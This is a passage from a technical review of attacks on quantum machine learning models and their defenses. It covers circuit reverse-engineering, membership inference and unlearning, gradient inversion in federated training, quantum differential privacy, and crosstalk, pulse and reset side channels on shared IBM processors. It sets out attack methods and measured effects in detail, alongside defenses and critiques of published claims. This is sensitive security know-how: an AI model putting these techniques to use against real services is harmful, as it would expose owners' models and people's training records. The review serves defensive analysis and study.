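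The insider also has to separate the model's trained angles from those that encode the data. Comparing several jobs helps, because angles that change between jobs depend on the input, while the others belong to the model. An insider who is also a customer can submit an input of zeros, so ordinary angle-encoding gates do nothing and only the trained rotations remain.

*The Quantum Imitation Game* compares original and recovered classifiers of different sizes and reports a mean error on the order of 10⁻² under specific conditions. A follow-up, *AI-Driven Reverse Engineering of QML Models* (Ghosh and Ghosh, 2025), uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it. The attacker compiles many circuits with known angles, trains the network to map the compiled circuits to the originals, and then applies it to the stolen circuit. For classifiers with four qubits and four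 layers, preparing the data and training the network took about 1,000 seconds, roughly 100 times faster than the earlier method, but the mean error rose to the order of 10⁻¹.

If these errors are in radians and the circuit has 16 trained angles, independent errors of 0.01 reduce the fidelity of the final state by about 0.0004, which can change an output by at most 0.04. Errors of 0.1 reduce it by about 0.04 and can change an output by up to 0.4. The faster method could therefore change many predictions, but its result would still be a good starting point for further training.

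Both methods address small circuits, and the evidence for larger ones concerns much coarser information. *Algorithmic Intent Leakage in Transpiled Quantum Circuits*, an IBM Research study, compiled circuits of 24 and 48 qubits for a simulated device and described each by ten features, such as its mix of gates. A standard classifier identified which of seven purposes a circuit served, with high accuracy when the training and test circuits had the same size or went through the same level of optimization. Attackers who can't read the circuit may be able to get similar information from power and timing traces.

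### When the model itself is a quantum state

Quantum operations cannot copy an unknown state. If a machine could copy two states |φ⟩ and |ψ⟩, their overlap ⟨φ|ψ⟩ would become ⟨φ|ψ⟩², because there would be two of each. Quantum operations preserve overlaps, so this is possible only if the overlap is 0 or 1, which means the states are perfectly distinguishable or identical. Measuring one copy of an n-qubit state yields at most n bits, too few to reconstruct a general state, whose complete description takes 4ⁿ − 1 numbers, more than a million for ten qubits.

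An owner could use this by distributing a model as quantum states, such as one reference state per class for customers to compare with their inputs. Each comparison generally disturbs the reference, so customers would have to get more copies from the owner. An unknown quantum process is similarly hard to characterize in full, since a reversible operation on n qubits also takes 4ⁿ − 1 numbers to describe.

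Those limits apply to complete descriptions of a model, and an attacker may need much less. *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* gives the example of a quantum nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar training example. An attacker who queries it with chosen quantum states can locate the boundaries between classes and, to some extent, extract the training data.

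The models in the experiments above don't have even this protection. Their trained angles are numbers in an ordinary file, and the processor uses them to prepare the quantum states anew for every shot, so an attacker can copy the file without copying a quantum state.

### Hiding the circuit

Adding gates that do no useful work is the lowest-overhead defense against an attacker who can read the circuit. *The Quantum Imitation Game* proposes dummy rotation gates with fixed angles. Adding two dummy qubits and two layers to a classifier with two qubits and three layers increased the attacker's work by about 1.76 times, with a performance overhead below 9%. That is a small obstacle, given that the circuit grows to four qubits and five layers. Fu and colleagues suggest dummy SWAP gates but did not test them. Neither measure hinders a customer who copies the model through queries, because the model's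 answers stay the same.

Logic locking makes part of the circuit depend on a secret key. In a simple version, the owner adds key qubits that control some of the gates, and the circuit works only if those qubits start in the right combination of 0s and 1s. Sixteen key qubits give 65,536 combinations, but they also require at least 16 more two-qubit gates. At the 0.12% error rate that Li and colleagues report for ibm_boston, those gates would remove about 2% of the signal, not counting any SWAP gates needed to connect the key qubits. The owner can hide the key from a compiler, but the provider needs it to run the circuit.

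Splitting the circuit gives each company only part of it. If the owner has two parts compiled separately and then joins them, the main drawback is that neither compiler can simplify gates across the split. The parts also need compatible qubit layouts, and the provider that runs the joined circuit still sees all of it. Running the parts on different providers' processors avoids this, but the owner must then reconstruct the effect of every gate that connected them. With the standard method, each cut CNOT multiplies the number of shots by nine, so cutting four requires 6,561 times as many. Providers that share their parts can still reassemble the model.

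A watermark can help prove theft but doesn't prevent it. Fu and colleagues suggest training the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, such as images with a small square in one corner, and then checking whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. They did not test this or measure its overhead. A copy trained only on ordinary images might not inherit the mark, but reconstructing the complete sum of waves would reproduce it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a less intrusive mark, the noise signature that the training hardware leaves in the model, but further training on another device could blur it.

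Blind quantum computation offers much stronger protection from the provider. In the best-known form, the client sends single qubits, each prepared with a secret random angle α. The provider entangles them in a fixed brick-like grid and measures them one by one at angles that the client specifies:

δ = φ + α + rπ

Here φ is the angle the computation needs, adjusted for earlier results, and r is a random bit that hides the meaning of the outcome. Because α is random, δ is equally likely to take any allowed value, whatever φ is. The provider learns the size of the grid but not the circuit, the data or the result.

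The grid is much larger than the original circuit. With the standard pattern, n rows and D layers of bricks need n(4D + 1) qubits, so nine rows and 20 layers need 729. The provider can, however, reuse qubits after measuring them. To study how this overhead grows for quantum models, *On the Computational Complexity of Blind Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) introduces MasonQ, a transpiler that converts IBM Qiskit circuits into these grids. MasonQ can calculate a grid's dimensions without computing every adjustment to φ, which makes larger circuits practical to analyze.

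Blind computation also requires the client to have equipment to prepare qubits and a quantum connection to the provider, whereas a service such as Amazon Braket receives a circuit as ordinary data. If the model's owner sells predictions, blind computation hides the model only from the company that runs it. Customers can still train copies on the answers they receive.

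## What a trained model reveals about its data

For some owners, the training data is more sensitive than the model. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. An attacker can look in the finished model's answers for signs that a record was used in training. When several organizations train a model together, the gradients they exchange may reveal entire records.

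### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. It works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a training image and 0.70 for a similar new image. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.05 for the training image and 0.36 for the new one. An attacker who knows the correct labels could guess that any image with a loss below 0.2 was in the training set.

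Su, He and colleagues (2026), in *From membership privacy leakage to Quantum Machine Unlearning*, trained a small neural network to guess whether a record was in a quantum model's training data. The attacker queries the quantum model and collects its expectation values, logits (the class scores before softmax), probabilities or losses. The attacker also uses records already labeled as members or non-members of the training data to train the network to tell the two groups apart. Su and colleagues describe this as a worst case. An attacker without such records could train imitation models on similar data and learn from those models' members instead.

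Su and colleagues attacked two ten-qubit models with five layers, trained on 600 images of the ten MNIST digits. The basic model compressed the images with principal component analysis, while the hybrid model processed them with a convolutional network. They then retrained each model without one digit and ran the attack on 100 images of that digit. The table gives the share of these images that the attack labeled as members.

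| Model and output used | Trained with the digit | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, loss, simulated | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Basic, logits, simulated | 83.6% | 11.7% |
| Basic, probabilities, simulated | 75.2% | 20.4% |
| Hybrid, loss, simulated | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| Hybrid, logits, simulated | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| Hybrid, probabilities, simulated | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| Basic, expectation values, device | 67.1% | 12.8% |
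| Hybrid, expectation values, device | 83.5% | 6.4% |

Su and colleagues used the superconducting processor Tianyan-504 through the cloud, with 4,096 shots per circuit. Its two-qubit gates failed 8.55% of the time. If each layer has nine such gates, only about 2% of runs would finish without a two-qubit error. The hybrid model was still about 90% accurate on this device, so its classical layers probably account for most of its accuracy and may cause much of the leak.

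These results show that the attack can detect whether a model was trained on a particular digit, which is easier than detecting whether it was trained on a particular image. A model that was never trained on 4s almost never predicts "4", so its loss is high on every 4, while a model trained on other 4s will usually classify a new one correctly. A training set of 600 images has only about 60 of each digit, so some of the 100 test images were probably never in it, yet the attack on the simulated hybrid model labeled all of them as members. Measuring the leak for individual records would require testing the attack on new images of the same digit and counting the false alarms.

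### Why collapse and no-cloning don't prevent the leak

An attacker with full access to an ordinary neural network can copy the values in its middle layers without affecting the result. In a quantum circuit, measuring a qubit partway through collapses its superposition, and the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state, prevents the attacker from measuring a copy instead. Su and colleagues conclude that the usual white-box attacks are unrealistic against a deployed quantum service.

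Membership inference doesn't need those intermediate states. It uses the final measurement results, which are ordinary numbers that anyone can copy.

The no-cloning theorem offers less protection against an attacker who has the circuit. A ten-qubit circuit is small enough to simulate classically, which gives the attacker every intermediate state. For a larger circuit, the attacker could run the first few layers many times and measure the resulting state, since each run prepares it anew. No-cloning does protect data that arrives as an unknown quantum state in only a few copies, for example over a quantum network.

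### Answering with fewer shots

Random errors in the model's answers can make it harder to tell whether an image was in the training data. Su and colleagues simulated the hybrid model with different numbers of shots and allowed the attacker one query per image. Going from 8,192 shots to 16 reduced the attack's success from about 94% to 67%, while the model's accuracy fell only from about 96% to 89%. The predicted label depends only on which class scores highest, whereas the attack relies on finer differences between the scores.

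Su and colleagues suggest 64 shots as a reasonable compromise. But an attacker who can repeat a query can average the answers, and 512 queries with 16 shots each give as much information as one query with 8,192 shots. The service could return a stored answer for a repeated query, but the attacker could get around this by changing the input very slightly.

### Making a model forget

Data protection laws can require an organization to delete a person's data on request, but a model trained on that data may still contain traces of it. Retraining the model without the data removes these traces but requires repeating the whole training process. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing model.

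Su and colleagues tested three methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the angles to raise the loss on the removed data:

θ ← θ + η ∇L

Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the removed data than for the rest. It estimates a parameter's importance F by averaging its squared gradients. If F_removed is more than α times F_retained, the method multiplies the parameter by

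β = min(λ F_retained / F_removed, 1)

Su and colleagues print the inverse of this ratio. With their settings for the hybrid model, α = 10 and λ = 0.2, the inverse gives β = 1 for every selected parameter and leaves the model unchanged, so it is presumably a misprint. The third method, relative gradient ascent, uses the same test to select parameters and applies gradient ascent only to those.

The table shows accuracy on the nine remaining digits.

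| Method | Hybrid, simulated | Hybrid, device | Basic, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 89.8% | 57.1% |
| Retrained without the digit | 95.8% | 90.7% | 64.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.5% | 86.6% | 54.4% |
| Selective dampening | 94.2% | 88.7% | 14.8% |
| Relative gradient ascent | 93.2% | 88.3% | 59.8% |

In all these tests, unlearning reduced accuracy on the removed digit to below 2% and the attack's success to below 7%. For the simulated hybrid model, unlearning took 14 to 42 seconds, compared with 322 seconds for retraining, and left accuracy 1.6 to 6.3 points below that of the retrained model. Dampening ruined the basic model, which Su and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of importance in a model that was already inaccurate. After further training on only the other nine digits, the hybrid model still recognized 92% of the images it was supposed to forget.

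Unlearning on a quantum processor can also need many shots. With 16 shots per measurement, gradient ascent followed nearly random directions and destroyed the model's accuracy on the retained digits. Dampening kept about 80% accuracy because it depends mainly on how the parameters rank in importance. Su and colleagues therefore recommend many shots for training and unlearning, but few for answering customers' queries.

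Removing one person's record has a different goal from removing a whole class. A model that has to forget every image of a 4 should have zero accuracy on 4s, but a model that never trained on one particular 4 should still recognize it. If unlearning made the model fail on that image alone, the failure would suggest that the image had once been in the training set.

### Recovering inputs from shared gradients

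Federated learning lets several organizations train a model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current parameters to each client, which computes gradients on its own records and returns only those gradients. The server combines them to update the model. The main threat is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the procedure but tries to reconstruct the records.

For some classical networks this takes a single division. Kumar, Heredge and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive variational quantum circuits provide inherent privacy in federated learning*, give the example of one fully connected layer followed by softmax. If the client trains on one record at a time, the gradients for the weight w_ij and the bias b_j are

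∂L/∂w_ij = (p_j − y_j) x_i and ∂L/∂b_j = p_j − y_j

where p_j is the predicted probability of class j and y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input feature x_i.

In a quantum model, the gradients depend on the input through sines and cosines, so several inputs may fit the same gradient. For example, a client training the one-qubit model with output cos(x + θ) might share the output's slope, −sin(x + θ). With θ = 0.3 and a private input of 1.40, the slope is −0.992, which fits both 1.40 and 1.14. If the client uses the same record in the next round, when θ is 0.5, the slope is −0.946. That slope fits 1.40 and 0.74, so only 1.40 fits both rounds.

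Kumar and colleagues propose making these equations too complicated to solve. Their encoding spreads each feature x over m qubits and rotates them by angles proportional to x, 5x, 25x and so on. The gradients of the squared loss can then contain 5^m frequencies. Four qubits per feature give 625 frequencies, from −312 to 312, so the server has to solve polynomial equations of degree 312 in each feature. Guessing an input and improving it step by step also becomes difficult, because the search can get stuck in any of exponentially many poor solutions.

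Kumar and colleagues argue that finding an exact or approximate solution would take time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of qubits. For exact solutions, they rely on an upper bound on the running time of methods such as Buchberger's algorithm, a standard way to solve polynomial systems. This bound does not rule out a faster method.

To remain trainable despite this complexity, the model is given a number of trainable angles that also grows exponentially with the number of qubits. If the number of angles doubled with each qubit, ten features with four qubits each, or 40 qubits in total, would require about a trillion angles.

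### Which circuits reveal their inputs

Heredge, Kumar and other colleagues criticized this design in *Prospects of Privacy Advantage in Quantum Machine Learning* (2024). They point out that a circuit with so many angles behaves almost randomly and has barren plateaus. They add that a classical model could also encode its data with high frequencies, so the protection might not be specific to quantum computing.

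The analysis separates the trainable part of the circuit from the encoding. Each trainable gate has the form e^(−iθH). Apart from constant factors, the matrices H of all the gates, together with every matrix obtained from them by repeatedly taking commutators AB − BA, span the circuit's dynamical Lie algebra. Its dimension is the number of linearly independent matrices among them. A one-qubit circuit with only R_Y gates has dimension 1. Adding R_Z gates raises it to 3, because the commutator of Y and Z is proportional to X. With n qubits, the dimension can reach 4ⁿ − 1.

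If the measured quantity belongs to this algebra, each gradient of the output is a linear combination of a fixed set of numbers:

C_j = Σ_β χ_jβ e_β

Here C_j is the gradient for the j-th angle, and e_β is the expectation value of the algebra's β-th matrix in the encoded input state. The server can calculate the coefficients χ_jβ because it knows the circuit and its current angles. If it has at least as many independent gradients as unknown values e_β, it can solve the equations for those values. For a ten-qubit circuit, the server needs 100 independent gradients if the algebra has dimension 100, and more than a million if the algebra is as large as possible.

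Heredge and colleagues call the list of values e_β a snapshot and call recovering it a weak privacy breach. The snapshot contains everything about the input that affects the output, for any setting of the trainable angles. A server could therefore use customers' snapshots to train the same circuit for another purpose without learning the original records. Calculating a snapshot efficiently also requires the algebra's matrices to have a reasonably short description, and Heredge and colleagues are unsure how many circuits meet this condition.

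A strong breach recovers the original input from the snapshot, and this depends on the encoding. If R_X(x) encodes one feature in one qubit, ⟨Z⟩ = cos x and ⟨Y⟩ = −sin x, which together determine x up to multiples of 2π. Kumar and colleagues proposed an encoding that gives each feature its own group of qubits, so the same approach works as long as the snapshot includes enough values for each group.

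If the encoding mixes many features, an attacker who treats it as a black box may have to search a grid of about (L/ε)^d points. Here d is the number of features, ε is the desired precision and L is a limit on how fast the encoded values can change. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and 20 features, the grid has 10²⁰ points. Heredge and colleagues conclude that this rules out an efficient attack, but an attacker who knows how the encoding works might avoid the full search.

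This creates a conflict between privacy and training. Circuits whose algebra grows only polynomially with the number of qubits tend to be easier to train, but they make snapshots easier to recover. An exponentially large algebra hides the snapshots but tends to produce barren plateaus. A model that is both trainable and private would therefore have to rely on its encoding to protect the original records.

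### An attack on trainable models

Papadopoulos, Eloul and colleagues (2025), in *A Numerical Gradient Inversion Attack in Variational Quantum Neural-Networks*, recovered inputs from gradients without first calculating a snapshot. The attacker starts with a random input x′, computes the gradients it would produce, and changes x′ to reduce their mean squared difference from the client's gradients. An ordinary search gets stuck because this difference, D, has many local minima. The attack therefore averages slopes over several distances:

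slope ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [D(x′ + nh) − D(x′ − nh)] / (2nh), for n from 1 to N

Here h is a small step. A large N smooths out the local minima and shows the overall direction, and the attack reduces N as it gets closer to the answer. Papadopoulos and colleagues also added a Kalman filter, which combines each new estimate with the previous ones.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attacked simulated models with two and six qubits, using data from a cosine function, MNIST digits or credit card fraud records. The main experiments used gradients from untrained models, but they showed separately that the same designs could learn these tasks. An attempt counted as successful if the mean squared error of the recovered input was at most 0.005. With the Kalman filter, 70% to 80% of attempts on six-qubit models succeeded within 250 iterations. The server does not need to know the record's label, and it can try again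 from a new starting point. At a 70% success rate, three independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

These results support the later analysis by Heredge and colleagues, since the models were trainable and still revealed their inputs. They don't disprove the earlier claim that the difficulty grows exponentially, because six qubits are too few to test it and the models used ordinary encodings. Kumar and Heredge also co-wrote the paper on this attack.

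Training on several records at once makes inversion harder, because the client shares only their combined gradients. In the small model that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, the attack recovered batches of two and three records but failed on larger ones. Slightly larger batches were therefore an effective defense for this model, which still reached 93% test accuracy on the cosine task with batches of five. The researchers argue that larger batches are not a sufficient defense because they make the model less accurate, and accuracy did fall to 66% with batches of 100. A model with more trainable angles would share more gradients, so the attack could recover larger batches from it.

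*DyLoC* (2025) proposes combining a hard-to-invert encoding with a trainable circuit that has a small algebra, and reports near-ideal protection against inversion of a leaked snapshot. The simulated attacker used Adam, a standard optimizer, starting far from the true input. The attack by Papadopoulos and colleagues would be a harder test, because they designed it for landscapes where such optimizers fail.

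### Quantum differential privacy

These defenses made particular attacks less successful, but a better attack could still work. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn. Suppose ρ and ρ′ are the quantum states that a process produces with and without one person's record. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every measurement M and every set S of possible outcomes,

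Pr[M(ρ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(ρ′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with ρ and ρ′ exchanged. With δ = 0, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. A positive δ allows small exceptions. If membership is equally likely either way, an attacker can guess it correctly at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1) of the time. That is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and 73% for ε = 1.

Shot noise alone may give no such guarantee when δ = 0. The one-qubit model always returns 0 at x = 0 but returns 1 in about 0.25% of shots at x = 0.1, so a single 1 proves that the input was not 0.

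Depolarizing noise fixes this by making every outcome possible. As in the robustness guarantee by Du and colleagues, noise of strength p before the measurement of one qubit leaves each outcome with a probability of at least p/2. If τ is the trace distance between the two original states, the probability of an outcome can differ by at most (1 − p)τ. One shot is therefore private with

ε = ln[1 + 2(1 − p)τ/p] and δ = 0

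As before, the owner needs 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots to keep the same precision, and each shot also gives the attacker more information. The table uses τ = 0.1 and shows how many shots are needed to match the precision of 100 noise-free shots near the decision boundary.

| Noise p | ε for one shot | Shots for the same precision | Sum of ε over those shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 123 | 127 |
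| 0.5 | 0.18 | 400 | 73 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 220 |

Adding up ε is the simplest rule for repeated measurements. Tighter rules give smaller totals, but they can't restore the protection. In every row, an attacker who sees the average could distinguish two suitably chosen states at this distance about 84% of the time, the same as without noise, because the attacker also benefits from the extra shots that restore the owner's precision. Noise protects privacy here only if the owner accepts less precise answers.

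Using this formula to protect training records requires a limit on τ, the distance between the states that models trained with and without the record would produce. Such a limit is hard to prove for a trained circuit. The usual alternative is to add noise during training. The client shortens any gradient longer than a limit C and adds Gaussian noise to each of its components, with standard deviation

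σ = C √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This standard formula applies for ε below 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 9.7C for a single record. Averaging over 100 records reduces it to 0.097C, because each record then has a hundredth of the influence. The protection also weakens with every training round, so small data sets and long training require much more noise or a weaker guarantee.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested noisy gradients experimentally. For a two-qubit model of the cosine function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 reduced the test score (R²) from 98% to 86% and raised the reported upper limit on the attack's mean squared error from 0.001 to 0.007. An attack with an error of 0.007 fails by their threshold, but the values it recovers are still typically only about 0.08 from the true ones. The experiment shows that noise made one attack less accurate, but it does not establish a value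 of ε. Su and colleagues likewise say that their results with fewer shots are not a formal privacy guarantee.

*Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) lists many studies of differential privacy in quantum federated learning, including one that uses quantum noise to reduce leakage. Noise from a real device can support a privacy guarantee only if its strength has a reliable lower limit. Routine recalibration or a better processor could reduce the noise and weaken the protection.

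### Training on a mixture of many records

Wang, Warrell and Gerstein (2025), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Training of Quantum Neural Networks by Using Mixed States*, propose hiding each record in a group. Their clients combine the encoded states of N records with the same label into one mixed state:

ρ̄ = (1/N) Σᵤ ρᵤ

The server trains on these mixtures and never receives the separate states. Because quantum circuits are linear, the output for a mixture ρ̄ is exactly the average of the outputs for the states in it. With an absolute-error loss and outputs rescaled between 0 and 1, training on mixtures is equivalent to training on the individual records. If a nonlinear function follows the measurement, this is only approximately true.

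Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on genetic data, including a real data set on brain disorders with 256 genetic variants per person. Models trained on groups of similar records performed about as well as models trained on individual records. Models trained on random groups did slightly worse. Using ten groups per class reduced the number of circuit executions about 25-fold.

The privacy argument relies on different sets of states being able to produce the same mixture. Equal parts of |0⟩ and |1⟩, for example, give the same mixed state as equal parts of the superpositions (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. But a server that knows every record must be either |0⟩ or |1⟩ could still infer that the group contains equal numbers of each. For two people with four genetic variants each, Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 7,000 combinations fit one mixture. That is more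 than the total number of combinations, since each variant has three possible values, which gives only 81 possible records and 3,321 possible pairs.

They also estimated ε for the measurement that best detects a particular record. With δ = 0.05, ε fell below 1 for groups of about 60 synthetic records and below 0.5 for groups of more than about 30 real ones. These estimates come from fitting normal distributions to data and assume that the attacker does not know who else is in the group, whereas ordinary differential privacy also protects against an attacker who knows every other record. A δ of 0.05 is also large, because a process that published each record with 5% probability would satisfy it.

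A weaker guarantee holds for any attacker and any measurement. Adding one record to make a group of N moves the mixed state by a trace distance of at most 1/N, so a single copy is private with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. For a group of 60, δ is about 0.017. However, every shot uses up one copy, and the simple bound for S copies is δ = S/N. For the same group, δ reaches 1 after 60 shots, far fewer than training takes, and the bound then guarantees no privacy.

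The client also has to prepare the mixtures on its own quantum device and send them to the server. The simplest way to prepare a mixture is to choose one of the group's records at random for each shot. On a cloud service that accepts only circuits, the client would have to submit the chosen record's encoding gates, and the provider could read the record from them.

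## Attacks through shared quantum hardware

A quantum processor isolates its users from one another less well than an ordinary computer does. Qubits on the same chip disturb one another, a qubit can keep a trace of its earlier state after a reset, and the control electronics draw power in a pattern that depends on the circuit. Attackers can use these effects to damage a model or learn about it. Many of the attacks require the attacker's and victim's circuits to run on the same processor at the same time, which major providers did not do with different customers' circuits as of October 2025, according to Tan and Szefer (2025).

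Crosstalk resembles Rowhammer, an attack on conventional computers in which a program accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows, although *Crosstalk Attacks and Defence in a Shared Quantum Computing Environment* (Harper, Tonekaboni et al., 2024) argues that this kind of attack is impossible on conventional computers. The main difference is that a memory bit either flips or doesn't, whereas crosstalk can rotate a qubit by any angle and so shift a quantum model's output by a small amount.

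### Errors from a neighbor's gates

Microwave pulses control the qubits on a superconducting chip. A pulse meant for one qubit can also drive others with similar frequencies, and residual coupling lets neighboring qubits affect each other even when no pulse is running. Two-qubit gates are a major source of these errors, so an attacker can cause errors in a victim's circuit by running many CNOT gates next to it.

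The review *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices* (2026) credits Ash-Saki and colleagues with the first study of this attack on IBM processors. Their main victim was a three-qubit version of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search that should make correct answers much more likely than wrong ones. After about 30 CNOTs on adjacent qubits, the correct answers were no more likely than the wrong ones. They also attacked a quantum classifier, and CNOTs on several neighboring pairs lowered its accuracy more than CNOTs on any single pair. Few other crosstalk studies have attacked a quantum model.

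Mehra and Kalev found that adding CNOTs to the attack could raise or lower the victim's accuracy, depending on the initial state of the attacker's qubits. Harper and colleagues found that attacks from nearby qubits did more harm on average, but the harm varied widely between locations. In Aranguren Arellano, Xie and Szefer's *QubitVise*, the attacker runs CNOTs on both sides of the victim.

*Schrödinger's Toolbox* (Campbell, 2025) mapped the damage across IBM's 127-qubit Eagle processors from an attack that used only X gates (which swap 0 and 1) and CNOTs. The errors reached qubits at most two connections away and largely disappeared once the attack stopped. Most were phase errors, which change the relation between a qubit's two amplitudes but not the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. Adding a Hadamard gate before measurement made these errors visible, and nearly half of the results then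 flipped, as expected if the phase were completely random.

Phase errors can change a prediction if more gates follow them. If the one-qubit model has a trained angle θ of 0.3, an input of 1.40 gives cos 1.70 = −0.13, so the model predicts class B. If the attack randomizes the phase between the encoding gate and the trained gate, the output becomes cos x cos θ = 0.16 and the prediction changes to class A. This moves the decision boundary back to π/2, where it was before training. Campbell didn't test a quantum model, but the example shows that random errors can change the label even with an unlimited number of shots.

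Leaving unused buffer qubits between customers' circuits weakened the attacks by Ash-Saki and colleagues. Campbell's results suggest that two buffer qubits would be enough against such attacks. On a line of qubits, placing two between four-qubit circuits would leave a third of the processor idle. Another defense, dynamical decoupling, flips an idle qubit back and forth so that a steady disturbance cancels out, but it works less well when the disturbance changes quickly. Mehra and Kalev got the best results by combining decoupling with buffer qubits.

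The residual coupling does less damage without repeated gates. In a simulation by Shubha and Farheen, an attacker who controlled two neighboring qubits could substantially change the measurement probabilities of a victim's single qubit. The same attack changed the output amplitudes of a small trained classifier by no more than 1%.

Attackers can also interfere with the measurement. Many superconducting chips read several qubits through one line, so the state of a neighboring qubit can affect the result. Suppose an attacker makes the device misread 10% of 0s as 1s and only 1% of 1s as 0s. An output f then becomes 0.89f − 0.09. At x = 1.5, the one-qubit model's output would fall from 0.071 to −0.027, which changes the label. Tan and Szefer treat readout crosstalk and gate crosstalk as separate types of attack.

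### Pulses tuned to the victim's qubit

An attacker who can design control pulses can affect qubits farther away. In *QubitHammer Attacks*, Tan, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) drove the attacker's own qubits with pulses at the victim qubit's frequency. They tested this on three 127-qubit IBM processors: Brisbane, Kyoto and Osaka.

They measured the damage with the variational distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the actual and expected probabilities. When only one result is correct, this equals the share of wrong results. Completely random results give 0.5 for one qubit and 0.75 for two. In the table, distance is the number of connections between attacker and victim. QAOA is an optimization algorithm that uses a parameterized circuit, so of the three victims it is the most like a quantum model.

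| Victim and processor | Attacker | Variational distance |
|---|---|---|
| Idle qubit 0, Brisbane | All 126 other qubits | 0.609 |
| Idle qubit 1, Brisbane | All 126 other qubits | 0.123 |
| Eight other idle qubits, tested one at a time, Brisbane | All 126 other qubits | 0.003–0.042 |
| Idle qubit 0, Kyoto | All 126 other qubits | 0.260 |
| Idle qubit 0, Kyoto | 36 qubits, distance 13 | 0.753 |
| Idle qubit 0, Kyoto | 34 qubits, distance 17 | 0.743 |
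| Grover on qubits 0 and 1, Kyoto | 56 distant qubits, six pulses each | 0.597 |
| Grover on qubits 0 and 1, Osaka | 56 distant qubits, seven pulses each | 0.791 |
| QAOA, Brisbane | Nearby qubits | 0.170 |
| QAOA, Brisbane | Distant qubits, four pulses each | 0.307 |

A result of 0.753 for a single idle qubit means the pulses turned it from 0 toward 1, because random errors alone would not flip it more than half the time. If a model relied on this qubit, an expectation value that should have been +1 would become about −0.5.

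Distance made little difference on Kyoto, and driving 36 distant qubits did more damage than driving all 126. The stray signals may partly cancel one another, and they may travel through shared control wiring instead of from qubit to qubit. Tan and colleagues didn't have the chips' physical layout, so they couldn't determine the cause.

Buffer qubits would not stop an attack that works across 17 connections. When harmless gates ran on the qubits between attacker and victim, the distance for Grover's algorithm was still 0.73. With dynamical decoupling, five pulses per attacking qubit gave a distance of 0.837 on Kyoto, compared with 0.541 without decoupling.

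Tan and colleagues conclude that the attack bypasses every defense proposed so far, including disabling qubit 0. Their measurements don't support the claim about qubit 0. The attack had only a small effect on qubit 1 and barely affected the other eight qubits they tested, so leaving qubit 0 unused would have prevented most of the damage. They argue that other qubits could be equally sensitive, which is possible on a 127-qubit chip. Removing customers' control over pulses would block the attack altogether, but they reject this because custom pulses have legitimate uses, including in quantum machine learning.

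### Learning what a neighbor is running

Crosstalk also lets an attacker spy on the victim. The attacker prepares qubits next to the victim's, does almost nothing with them, and counts how often they return 1 when they should return 0. In *Crosstalk-induced Side Channel Threats in Multi-Tenant NISQ Computers*, Choudhury, Mude and colleagues (2025) used this method to identify which algorithm a victim was running, without special privileges.

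According to *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices*, the error counts on IBM processors reflected the total number of CNOTs in the victim's circuit. Choudhury and colleagues argue that an attacker could in principle also learn which pairs of qubits the gates acted on and when. They represented each circuit's CNOTs as a graph and trained a neural network to identify the circuit from that graph. The network was 85.7% accurate on 336 circuits from a general benchmark collection, but it can identify only circuits that resemble those in its database.

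This attack would reveal a quantum model's design more readily than its trained angles, because changing a rotation angle doesn't change the pattern of CNOTs. It could also reveal the encoding, because amplitude encoding usually needs many two-qubit gates and simple angle encoding needs none. The attacker could then choose a suitable substitute model for an evasion or extraction attack.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest compiling the same circuit in different ways and placing it on different qubits, so that it no longer leaves one recognizable pattern. Some of these versions will need more two-qubit gates, which make the victim's results less accurate.

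### Traces left after a reset

A processor has to return its qubits to 0 before the next circuit starts. A common method is to measure each qubit and flip it if the result is 1. If the device misreads the qubit or the flip fails, the next circuit starts with a trace of the previous result.

In 2022, Mi and colleagues studied whether information about a qubit's state survives resets on seven-qubit IBM processors. Their targets were qubits in simple prepared states, not quantum models. According to *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices*, correlations with the original state remained after as many as 31 resets.

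Extracting useful information takes many observations. If a qubit returns 1 after the reset in 3% of cases when it previously held 1, and in 1% when it held 0, the attacker would need about 750 shots to tell the two cases apart reliably. A single handover from one customer to the next provides only one observation, so the attacker needs a provider that alternates between the two customers' shots. The traces could then reveal the model's average outputs, and therefore its predictions, without changing them.

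Mi and colleagues' defense repeats the reset a random number of times and adds idle time to hide that number. It left weaker correlations than a reset of the whole system and was about 300 times faster. But a co-tenant can still detect when the resets happen by preparing neighboring qubits in the state 1 and watching for disturbances. From the timing, the co-tenant can tell how long the victim's circuit ran before its last measurement.

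Superconducting qubits also have energy levels above those that represent 0 and 1. The pulse that flips a qubit in an ordinary reset is tuned to the energy difference between 0 and 1, so it may not affect a qubit in a higher level. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues on securing resets against attacks that use these levels. If a customer left a qubit in a higher level, the next customer's gates would not act on it as intended, and a quantum model that used it could make wrong predictions.

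### Power and timing traces

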